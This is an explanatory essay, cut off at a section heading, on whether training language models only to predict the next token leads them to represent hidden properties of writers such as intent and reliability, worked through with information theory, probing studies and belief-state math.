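# Does next-token prediction make language models represent hidden properties of text?

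## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots on such models. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train the model only to predict text from a very large collection. They don't label each passage with who wrote it, what the writer wanted, or whether it is true.

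According to a widely repeated argument, the model must pick up much of this information anyway. People's reasons for writing affect their wording, so a program that predicts the wording very well should end up with some internal record of those reasons. More ambitious versions extend this to how reliable the writer is and whether they are deceiving someone. The argument mixes claims about mathematics with claims about real networks, and the two need different kinds of evidence.

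### Tokens, loss and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In a typical training step they describe, the model receives "The cat is on the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are little better than chance.

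The next-token loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which each token $x_k$ contributes $-\log p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$. The loss is the average of these contributions over all the tokens. If the next token is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69 (using natural logarithms). With a probability of 0.05, it contributes 3.00. The formula uses only the probability of the token that occurred and has no term for the writer's intent or honesty.

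To turn incoming tokens into probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) gave researchers a standard way to describe this process. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) describes how each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back. If the stream at some token holds (0.2, −1.0) and a layer outputs (0.5, 0.3), the stream becomes (0.7, −0.7). Real streams have thousands of entries. A final step converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

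Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train separately, to find out what the activations contain. They might record the activations at the last token of a thousand film reviews, half of them favourable, and look for weights that make the weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, positive for the favourable reviews and negative for the rest. If the same weights also work on new reviews, the property is linearly decodable. The probe is trained on labels that the language model never receives.

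### Hidden properties and implicit classifiers

A hidden property, or latent variable, is a feature of the process that produced a text which the text does not spell out but which affects its wording. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a scene in a bar. A predictor that takes only the last few words into account might continue with "three course menu". The latent context "friends in a bar" puts more weight on "beer" and "wine". If $z$ stands for the hidden property, the correct prediction is an average over its possible values:

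$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{past}) \; p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{past})$$

The term $p(z \mid \text{past})$ is the posterior, the probability of each value of the property given the text so far.

To build an ordinary spam filter, an engineer collects thousands of messages, has people mark each one as spam or not, and trains a program whose loss rises when it gets the mark wrong, so the program learns to detect spam. A text predictor gets the same messages without the marks. Suppose that "suspended" follows "Your account has been" 30% of the time in spam and 2% of the time in ordinary mail, and that the phrase is equally common in both. A predictor that ignores the difference can at best give "suspended" a probability of 16%. Now suppose the earlier part of a message makes it 90% likely to be spam. A predictor that uses this gives "suspended" a probability of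 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2%, or 27.2%, and when the word appears, the loss on it is 1.30 instead of 1.83. In messages that look ordinary, the same predictor can shift probability from "suspended" to other words, such as "updated".

So telling spam from ordinary mail lowers the predictor's loss, even though its training data contain no labels. An implicit classifier is a model that computes something like a posterior over a property without receiving labels for it. Unlike the filter, though, the predictor gains nothing from telling the two kinds of mail apart where they continue in the same way, and its loss does not refer to spam as people define it. The predictor might separate urgent messages from calm ones instead, and this proxy would work almost as well if most urgent messages are spam.

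### The argument in steps

1. **Writers with hidden properties produce the text.** Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes this with a model from philosophy: a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention gives rise to an utterance. Training text is a large sample of utterances with the beliefs, desires and intentions left out. Andreas calls this a simplification, since the text also includes machine-generated pages and writing with no particular communicative intention. Whether deceptiveness, for example, varies across the text as something distinct from topic or style is a question for each property separately, and studies of intent, truth, source reliability and deception test it.

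2. **Those properties change what comes next.** Andreas imagines a text that has just reached "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A plausible continuation depends on what else a person with this odd belief is likely to believe. The question that tests this step is how much a property is worth to a predictor, that is, how far the loss falls when the predictor takes it into account.

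3. **A good predictor therefore infers them.** What an ideal predictor has to remember about the past is a mathematical question, and part of the answer involves belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of whatever generates the text.

4. **Its activations therefore encode them.** Researchers can check this most cleanly in small networks trained on artificial data, where they know the hidden variable. For real models two further questions arise: what a low loss fixes about the encoding and what it leaves open, and how much a successful probe proves.

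The move from step 3 to step 4 depends heavily on what "infers" means. It can mean that the predictor's outputs vary with the evidence as correct inference would require. It can also mean that the network computes the posterior as a separate quantity that a probe could find. A program might satisfy the first, weaker description without satisfying the second.

### Where the argument comes from

Andreas made two claims in 2022. The first, C1, is that language models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents in it. The second, C2, is that these representations are causally linked to the model's predictions, so they relate to the generated text roughly as a person's intentions relate to what the person writes.

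Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe everything on both lists, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions from one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them, with no information about who wrote what. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each token is one randomly drawn proposition, and the lists are equally long and do not overlap, an author who believes everything will produce five propositions from a single list about one time in sixteen. Those five propositions look the same as ones from an author who believes only that list, so the best accuracy any reader could reach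 from the same text, called the Bayes ceiling, is also about 98%. On these assumptions, the probe reached that ceiling. To illustrate C2, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for type-A articles, and the network then generated propositions that a type-A author would write 89% of the time.

This result is clear, but it comes from a very simple world, and Andreas did not claim that it carries over directly to real text. His evidence from real text included a neuron that tracked sentiment in a model trained on product reviews. He described the findings as narrow slices of beliefs and intentions, useful for specific tasks, and noted that all the experiments were in English.

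Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, put the idea more boldly in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. Asked whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever do more than match human performance, he replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token. He added that people behave as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that all of these "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He offered this as reasoning and cited no experiment. "Understand" is also a stronger word than the argument needs, because the four steps above require only that the model represents the property. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses cases from philosophy to argue that having representations like those of a world model does not amount to understanding, though it leaves open that AI models may reach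 understanding in other ways.

The argument remains popular. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story that a pre-trained model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that generating this ending requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of Linda, David and the story's implicit author. The story states David's ambition outright, so it is an easier case than one in which a writer conceals an intention. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page for general readers from If Anyone Builds It, goes further, arguing that to predict a physics professor's answer to a new question, a system must predict the professor's silent reasoning, and that a system that can do this must be able to reason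 about physics at least as well as the professor.

In lecture slides, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) restates her long-held objection that language models receive only linguistic form, and that even an intelligent learner given only form would learn only patterns in form. Those who argue that next-token prediction makes models represent hidden properties of text can accept that models receive only form. They claim that differences between writers leave patterns in form, and that a good predictor has to exploit them. The two sides still disagree about whether exploiting these patterns ever amounts to representing the writer's intention.

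Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised another objection in September 2025, in a conversation with Patel titled *Richard Sutton*. He argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, they imitate people who have a model of the world, which is not the same as having one. This seriously challenges what Sutskever said about underlying reality, but it challenges the claim about writers much less, because that claim is about systems that predict what a person would say.

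### Three meanings of "forces"

People who say that prediction forces a model to represent hidden properties may have any of three claims in mind.

One version of the claim is about every ideal predictor, meaning a system that gives exactly the right probabilities after every possible text. This version needs a proof, but the proof constrains the predictor's outputs and the information they depend on more than its internal workings. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that answers every question by looking up a stored reply. Millière and Buckner treat Blockhead as the null hypothesis that evidence about language models has to refute. A vast table of stored probabilities could likewise be an ideal predictor without computing a posterior over anything. No real network has room for such a table, but even in more realistic designs the outputs do not fully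 determine the internal representation. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that a suitable finite summary of the past is enough for optimal token prediction, and that a linear fit identifies the summary only up to an invertible change of coordinates. The internal vector can also change in directions that do not affect the token scores.

A stronger claim is that every network with a low loss represents the relevant hidden properties. A single counterexample would refute it, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, though they studied planetary orbits rather than text. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted trajectories well, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the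 gravitational force on a planet. If the model had organised its predictions around Newton's laws, it should have generalised correctly from these examples. Instead, its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one slice of the data to another.

The test measures how a model extrapolates after further training, so a probe might still find information about forces in the original activations. But the test does show that accurate prediction does not require the explanation a physicist would give. Vafa and colleagues point out that Kepler used ellipses to predict orbits with great precision decades before Newton explained them. With text, the loss is also an average over all tokens, so a network can ignore a property that affects only a few of them and still have a low loss.

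The most modest claim is about the networks that training actually produces. C1 and C2 are claims of this kind, since Andreas wrote about "current" models and said "sometimes". Only experiments can settle such a claim, and the answer may vary with the architecture, the data and the property. The training objective alone is little evidence either way. Millière and Buckner describe a "Redescription Fallacy", which is to conclude that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its workings can be described as mere next-token prediction. They point out that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it still produces harmony. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point with a finding from Anthropic. To predict where a line of text will break, the company's model Claude tracks its position in the line along a helix in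 a six-dimensional space, which would be hard to guess from the training objective.

Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers reward certain kinds of answer, so their outputs are no longer pure predictions. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that the internal features from pre-training mostly keep their meaning afterwards, which would let findings about pre-trained models carry over. Andreas worried that training may not find the right hidden variables in the first place. In decades of work on grammar induction, where programs try to learn sentence structure from unlabelled text, the programs have often learned the wrong structure, and as few as tens of labelled examples greatly improved the results.

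## How much a hidden property is worth to a predictor

The second step of the argument is that hidden properties affect what comes next. The size of this effect matters because training can favour tracking a property only to the extent that doing so improves the network's predictions. Information theory gives an exact measure of that improvement, which can be very small even for a property that people consider important.

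### The ideal prediction as a mixture

As in the bar example, the ideal prediction is an average over the values of the hidden property. With $x$ for the next token, $c$ for the context and $z$ for the property, it reads

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\; p(x \mid z, c)$$

The first factor, the posterior, depends on how common each value of the property is and how strongly the context points to that value. The second factor is the prediction someone would make from the same context if they also knew the value.

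*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a". In the paper's simplified model, the next word must concern royalty, but the ruler's gender is uncertain. If the posterior probability is 60% for a male ruler and 40% for a female one, the ideal prediction is 60% "king" and 40% "queen".

Theorists often simplify the second factor. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that once the hidden concepts are known, the rest of the context makes no difference to the next token. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) study a case where this holds exactly. Each token comes independently from one of a fixed set of sources, so the posterior over sources is enough for ideal next-token prediction. In ordinary text, the rest of the context still matters. A writer's reliability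 does not determine whether the sentence is about tax or tennis, so $c$ has to stay in the second factor.

### The cost of ignoring evidence

Suppose that two predictors both use the context $c$, but only one of them also uses a further piece of evidence $e$, such as an earlier statement by the same writer. When token $x$ occurs, the loss of the predictor that ignores $e$ is higher by $\log \frac{p(x \mid c, e)}{p(x \mid c)}$. On a single token this can be negative, because good evidence sometimes misleads. Its average over the tokens that could follow is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

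$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c,e)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c)\big) = \sum_x p(x \mid c,e)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid c,e)}{p(x \mid c)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions agree. Averaging it over all contexts and all evidence gives

$$\sum_{c,e,x} p(c,e,x)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid c,e)}{p(x \mid c)} = I(X; E \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the evidence. It measures how much the evidence reduces uncertainty about the next token for a predictor that already has the context. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, uses the same identity to work out what a network loses when its internal summary merges contexts that it should keep apart. In one example, two equally likely contexts call for opposite predictions, 90% to 10% and 10% to 90%. A predictor that cannot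 tell them apart can do no better than 50% to 50%, which costs it 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, on average. (Losses are in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with logarithms to base 2. One bit is 0.69 nats.)

Suppose that the evidence bears on the next token only through the hidden property. If every value of the property leads to the same prediction, the second factor in the mixture comes out of the sum. The posterior probabilities add up to 1 whatever the evidence is, so the prediction does not change and ignoring the evidence does not increase the expected loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* states the corresponding rule for networks, which is that a summary of the past may drop whatever does not change the next-token distribution. On the same assumption, evidence about a property can never reduce the expected loss more than knowing the property would.

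In real text, evidence about a hidden property usually affects the next token in other ways too. A false statement about the Moon lowers the odds that the writer is reliable, but it also makes further words about the Moon more likely. A predictor that couldn't use the statement would predict much worse, mostly for reasons unrelated to reliability. So if context greatly improves a model's predictions, that is weak evidence that information about any particular hidden property improves them much.

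### A worked example

Suppose a writer is reliable with probability 0.7. Reliable writers state truths 95% of the time, and other writers 60% of the time. Given the type of writer, the truth of each statement is independent of the others. To keep the example simple, the predictor only has to give the probability that the next statement is true, and it can check earlier statements perfectly.

Before any statement, the probability that the next one is true is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845. A false statement has probability 0.155, and reliable writers contribute 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of that. After one false statement, the probability that the writer is reliable is 0.035 / 0.155, or about 0.23, and the probability that the next statement is true falls to about 0.68. The table gives both cases. The saving is the divergence, in bits, between the updated prediction and the original 0.845.

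| First statement | How often | Posterior of "reliable" | Chance the next is true | Saving on the next (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.875 | 0.005 |
| False | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.679 | 0.123 |

The average saving is 0.845 × 0.005 + 0.155 × 0.123, or about 0.024 bits. Four-fifths of it comes from the false statements, though they are much rarer. A predictor given the writer's type from the start would save 0.130 bits per statement, so one earlier statement provides less than a fifth of the possible saving.

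Small changes to the example sharply reduce the saving. If only 5% of writers are unreliable instead of 30%, the average falls from 0.024 to 0.005 bits. If 30% are still unreliable but state truths 85% of the time, it falls to about 0.0005 bits. The second drop is so steep because the two kinds of writer now differ less in how often they state truths, which makes the first statement weaker evidence about the writer and also makes knowing the writer less useful for predicting the second statement.

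The example makes the predictor's task easier by telling it whether each earlier statement is true. A language model would have to recognise a false statement before it could learn anything from it. A model that couldn't do this might still get part of the improvement in prediction from a proxy, such as spelling mistakes, if unreliable writers also tend to spell badly.

### Properties that last for a whole document

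Most interesting properties of a writer do not change from one sentence to the next, so evidence about them accumulates. This accumulation is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "reliable" divided by the probability of "unreliable". As Chedid shows, each independent observation then adds a fixed amount. In the example, the log-odds start at $\log_2(0.7/0.3) = 1.22$. A true statement adds $\log_2(0.95/0.60) = 0.66$ and a false one adds $\log_2(0.05/0.40) = -3$, so it takes five true statements to outweigh one false one.

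The saving recurs at every later statement, averaging 0.024 bits on the second and 0.076 bits on the sixth, and approaching 0.130 bits as the posterior settles. After that, the predictor keeps saving that much per statement, but further evidence about the writer adds almost nothing. Over a document of any length, a predictor that has to infer the type uses at most 0.88 bits more in total than one that knew it from the start, because the initial uncertainty about a 70/30 property is 0.88 bits.

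*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to text from many sources. It describes a hierarchy of properties that a predictor can infer as it reads, starting with the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude. A predictor can tell some sources apart at once. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, half the sequences mention Mr. Dursley and half mention Mr. Wonka, so the first appearance of either name identifies the kind of sequence. Other sources use the same tokens in slightly different proportions, so a predictor can tell them apart only slowly.

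Riechers and colleagues studied the slow kind by training transformers on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. The networks' losses at each position closely matched the theoretical values for an ideal predictor. With many different coins in the bag, the average excess loss after $\ell$ flips is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, so seeing twice as many flips halves it. But when the researchers tested the networks on a fair coin, the expected loss rose at first, because the early flips of a fair coin often look like those of a biased one. Tracking a hidden property lowers the average loss over the training data, but it can make predictions worse for a particular kind of document.

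Evidence in real text also adds up more slowly than in these examples, because successive sentences are not independent. Ten false claims copied from the same bad source, for instance, are weaker evidence about a writer than ten independent mistakes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how language models respond to more examples in a prompt, using evidence that grows less than proportionally with their number. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) adopts a similar form and attributes the diminishing returns to correlated observations.

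### What training picks up first

The training loss is an average over all tokens, so the benefit of tracking a property is the average reduction in loss at the tokens where it helps, multiplied by the fraction of tokens where it helps. If knowing whether a statement is true helped predict one token in fifty, and lowered the loss at those tokens by 0.076 bits, the average loss would fall by about 0.0015 bits per token. A grammar rule that gave the same reduction at every second token would lower the average loss by 25 times as much.

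Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of learning on this kind of accounting. They assume that a network learns in discrete units, called quanta, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th unit is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and each unit reduces the loss by the same amount where it is needed, the excess loss after learning $n$ units is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. In the theory, a network's number of parameters limits how many units it can learn. Each unit also requires the same minimum number of training examples, so a unit that is needed a hundred times less often takes a hundred times as much text to learn.

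To test the idea, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to find the three relevant bits out of a hundred and report whether their sum was odd or even. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the first puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, most of them quite suddenly, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

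Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real language models. They measured the loss of Pythia, a family of openly released models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that many skills each contribute a little to the same prediction. The most common result was a loss close to zero, but the average loss came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Inferring a hidden property of the writer could plausibly help predict some of these harder tokens, but it would be one of many skills that reduce the loss on them, and much of that loss may be irreducible.

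*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a more mathematical account of the order in which models learn distinctions. It analyses a table of which words can follow which contexts, and splits the table into independent patterns ranked by strength. In a simplified model of training, stronger patterns are learned faster. For sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is the dog", the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. If real training works similarly, a language model should learn a distinction that changes a large part of the vocabulary, such as genre, well before one that changes a few words, such as whether a writer believes what they are saying.

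When a network learns a skill depends on how hard the skill is to learn as well as how useful it is. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a priority for each skill by dividing how often it is needed in the data by how hard it is to acquire given the skills already in place. When they trained a network on 64 puzzles of equal difficulty, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. They then built puzzles in which one calculation, the parent, could serve as a step towards another, the child. The network learned the parent first when the child appeared 1.1 times as often, but when the child appeared five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parent as a step.

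Hidden properties resemble the parent in these puzzles. A network could learn that a writer is unreliable and derive many predictions from that, or it could learn each prediction separately. If the consequences are common and the property is hard to infer, the network may learn the separate shortcuts first. Those shortcuts may also provide most of the possible reduction in prediction loss, so learning the property later would help less.

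Difficulty seems to matter in full-size models too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage, and logic, with multi-step arithmetic among the last. The order was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.81), even though they came from four families and their training data differed. If only frequency in the data mattered, the order should vary more. The agreement held only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, not at a fraction of each model's best score. The tasks did not include judging a writer's intent or honesty, so the study doesn't show when models learn to do so.

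A network with limited capacity may also never learn the less valuable items. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set, learned almost none when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. The best way to use limited capacity is to fill it with the items that lower the loss most per unit of capacity, so an item just below the cut-off gets none. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar frequency threshold for individual facts,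 with larger models learning rarer facts.

These results concern facts, which a network must store one by one. A general feature such as reliability might take up much less space relative to how much it improves prediction, so the same thresholds may not apply. However, weak signals do seem to get a small share of a network's activations. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) suggests that this is why a planted variable that supplied only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token was faintly represented.

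More training on the same text won't necessarily teach a model rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills, so both model size and the amount of distinct text limit what a model can learn. However, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training, and a rival account in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, fits the published figures somewhat better.

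The value of a hidden property also depends on when the clues to it appear and when they become useful. If the only evidence of a lie comes in the last paragraph, the predictor has few tokens left on which to use it. In other documents the clues come early but help only much later, as when a narrator's small slips foreshadow a confession, so noticing a clue when it appears does not improve the prediction of the next token.

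In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how a network can learn features with no immediate use. In a transformer, later positions can read the activations at earlier ones, so training to reduce errors at later tokens can lead the network to compute something in advance. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps in one place tends to appear in others. When they blocked both routes in small networks, probes recovered features with no immediate use much less well.

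They also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented squares that did not affect the next legal moves, but probes read them less accurately than squares that did. For the squares with no immediate effect, the direct training signal from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero, and the training signal came through the indirect routes.

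## What an ideal predictor has to remember

An ideal predictor could keep the whole text and reread it before each prediction. Working out what it can forget without predicting worse is harder, but researchers in physics and statistics solved that problem about twenty years before large language models existed.

### Summaries that lose nothing

A statistic is any summary that someone can compute from the past. Zhang and colleagues call a summary $s$ predictive sufficient if it gives the same next-token probabilities as the full text:

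$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

This definition considers only the next token, so the list of next-token probabilities is itself a sufficient summary, even if it leaves out other information about the writer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires the summary to give the same probabilities as the full text for all future tokens.

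Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, identified the smallest summary that meets the stricter standard. They put two pasts in the same group only if both give the same probability to every possible continuation, however long:

$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \quad\text{if}\quad P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}') \ \text{ for every future}$$

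One way to find the groups is to start by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. The final groups are the causal states. If a predictor merges two of them, it has to make one prediction where two different ones are correct. Splitting them further uses more memory without improving the predictions.

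Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does. They also proved that any other summary that predicts equally well determines the causal state, except for pasts with zero probability, and that no such summary needs less memory. The causal state therefore keeps exactly the information from the past that helps predict later text.

The name "causal state" can mislead, because a causal state is a set of texts that share the same probabilities for every possible continuation, and it need not correspond to anything in a writer's head. Shalizi and Shalizi write in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that it is not clear these states are causal in any strong sense, but that they needed some name. The original proofs assume a stationary process, whose statistics are the same at every position.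 Documents with a beginning and an end don't fit that assumption, though the rule for grouping pasts still makes sense for them.

Storing the causal state can take more bits than it removes from the predictor's total expected loss. In the earlier example of reliable and unreliable writers, each possible number of false statements among the first ten leads to a different posterior, so exact prediction requires remembering that number, which has an entropy of about 2.4 bits. But the number helps only as evidence about whether the writer is reliable, which has an initial uncertainty of 0.88 bits, so remembering it can lower the total expected loss on the rest of the document by at most 0.88 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, in general, the memory in the causal states is never less than the information that the past and the future share. A network with limited capacity might therefore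 do better with a rougher summary of the past.

### Updating a belief, token by token

For a simple enough source, the ideal predictor's calculation can be written out in full. A hidden Markov model is a machine that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, $\eta$, which is a row of numbers giving the probability of each hidden state. After seeing token $x$, the observer replaces $\eta$ with

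$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ is a table with one row and one column for each hidden state. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying $\eta$ by this table gives, for each state, the probability that the machine emits $x$ and ends up in that state. Multiplying the result by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds these probabilities together, so the denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

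Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the rule with what they call the zero-one-random process. The machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. State $S_0$ emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, which emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. With the states in that order, the two tables are

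$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An observer who joins at a random moment starts from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Suppose the first token is 0. A machine in $S_0$ always emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, so $S_1$ gets weight $\tfrac13$. A machine in $S_R$ emits 0 half the time and moves to $S_0$, so $S_0$ gets weight $\tfrac16$. A machine in $S_1$ never emits 0, so $S_R$ gets weight 0. The weights sum to $\tfrac12$, and dividing by that gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0)$. If the next token is 1, the machine cannot have been in $S_0$, so it was in $S_1$ and is now in $S_R$. The table shows this sequence and some others.

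| Tokens so far | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

After "01" and after "10", the observer makes the same 50–50 prediction for the next token, but for different reasons. After "01", the observer knows which state the machine is in, and that state emits a random bit. After "10", the machine's state already determines the next token, but the observer doesn't know which of two states it is in. If the next token is 0, the observer can be certain that the one after it will be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

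Suppose one reader knows that a writer states truths 75% of the time, and another thinks the rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. Both give the writer's next statement a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, the first reader gives the following statement a 75% chance again, while the second gives it 78%.

In the zero-one-random process, the observer is certain of the machine's state after at most three tokens. With other sources, the observer never becomes certain, or has to keep track of much more before it does. Shai and colleagues also describe a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. Five hidden states are enough to generate it, but an observer predicting it passes through 36 different belief states. A predictor that knows how a source works therefore still has to work out which state the source is in.

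### Why scoring one token at a time is enough

A predictor that treats "01" and "10" as the same loses nothing on the third token, but it does worse on the fourth if it keeps only the merged summary and cannot look back. If the third token is 0, the full sequence determines the fourth, yet the predictor can do no better than 50–50, which adds one bit of loss. If the third token is 1, merging adds about 0.31 bits. The average increase on the fourth token is 0.66 bits. Although training scores only the next token at each position, it adds up the loss over all positions, so it penalises the predictor for discarding information it needs one step later.

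Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that a predictor's internal state satisfies two conditions:

1. The state always gives the best possible prediction of the next token.
2. The current state and the next token together fix the next state, with no other access to the past.

If both conditions hold, the state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future at any distance. The probability of the next two tokens is the probability of the first, given the current state, multiplied by the probability of the second, given the state after the first. The first condition makes both factors correct. The second lets us calculate the later state from the current one for each possible first token, so the current state is enough to predict both tokens. The same argument extends to three tokens,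 four, and so on.

Recurrent neural networks satisfy the second condition by design. They read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size set of numbers forward. As *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes, those numbers and the future inputs are enough to compute all later outputs. So if a recurrent network predicts every next token perfectly, its state must distinguish all the causal states. It may also make further distinctions, so *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) treats a network's learned states as refinements of the causal states.

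The theorem does not cover transformers, which can use attention to read the activations at earlier tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the only texts are "ACA" and "BCB". Because "C" follows both "A" and "B", a perfect next-token predictor can produce the same final vector after either letter, provided it can still retrieve the first letter later. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a transformer with the best possible loss must hold, at each position, the information needed to predict the whole future, perhaps spread across the layers of the residual stream. Their experiments on small transformers support this.

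Even for recurrent networks, the proof applies only when the predictions are exactly right. A network with an almost perfect loss may still give the same state to pasts that differ only in the probabilities of very rare continuations. The theorem is about what information the state contains, so the network need not store it as a list of probabilities.

### When the summary is a belief about something recognisable

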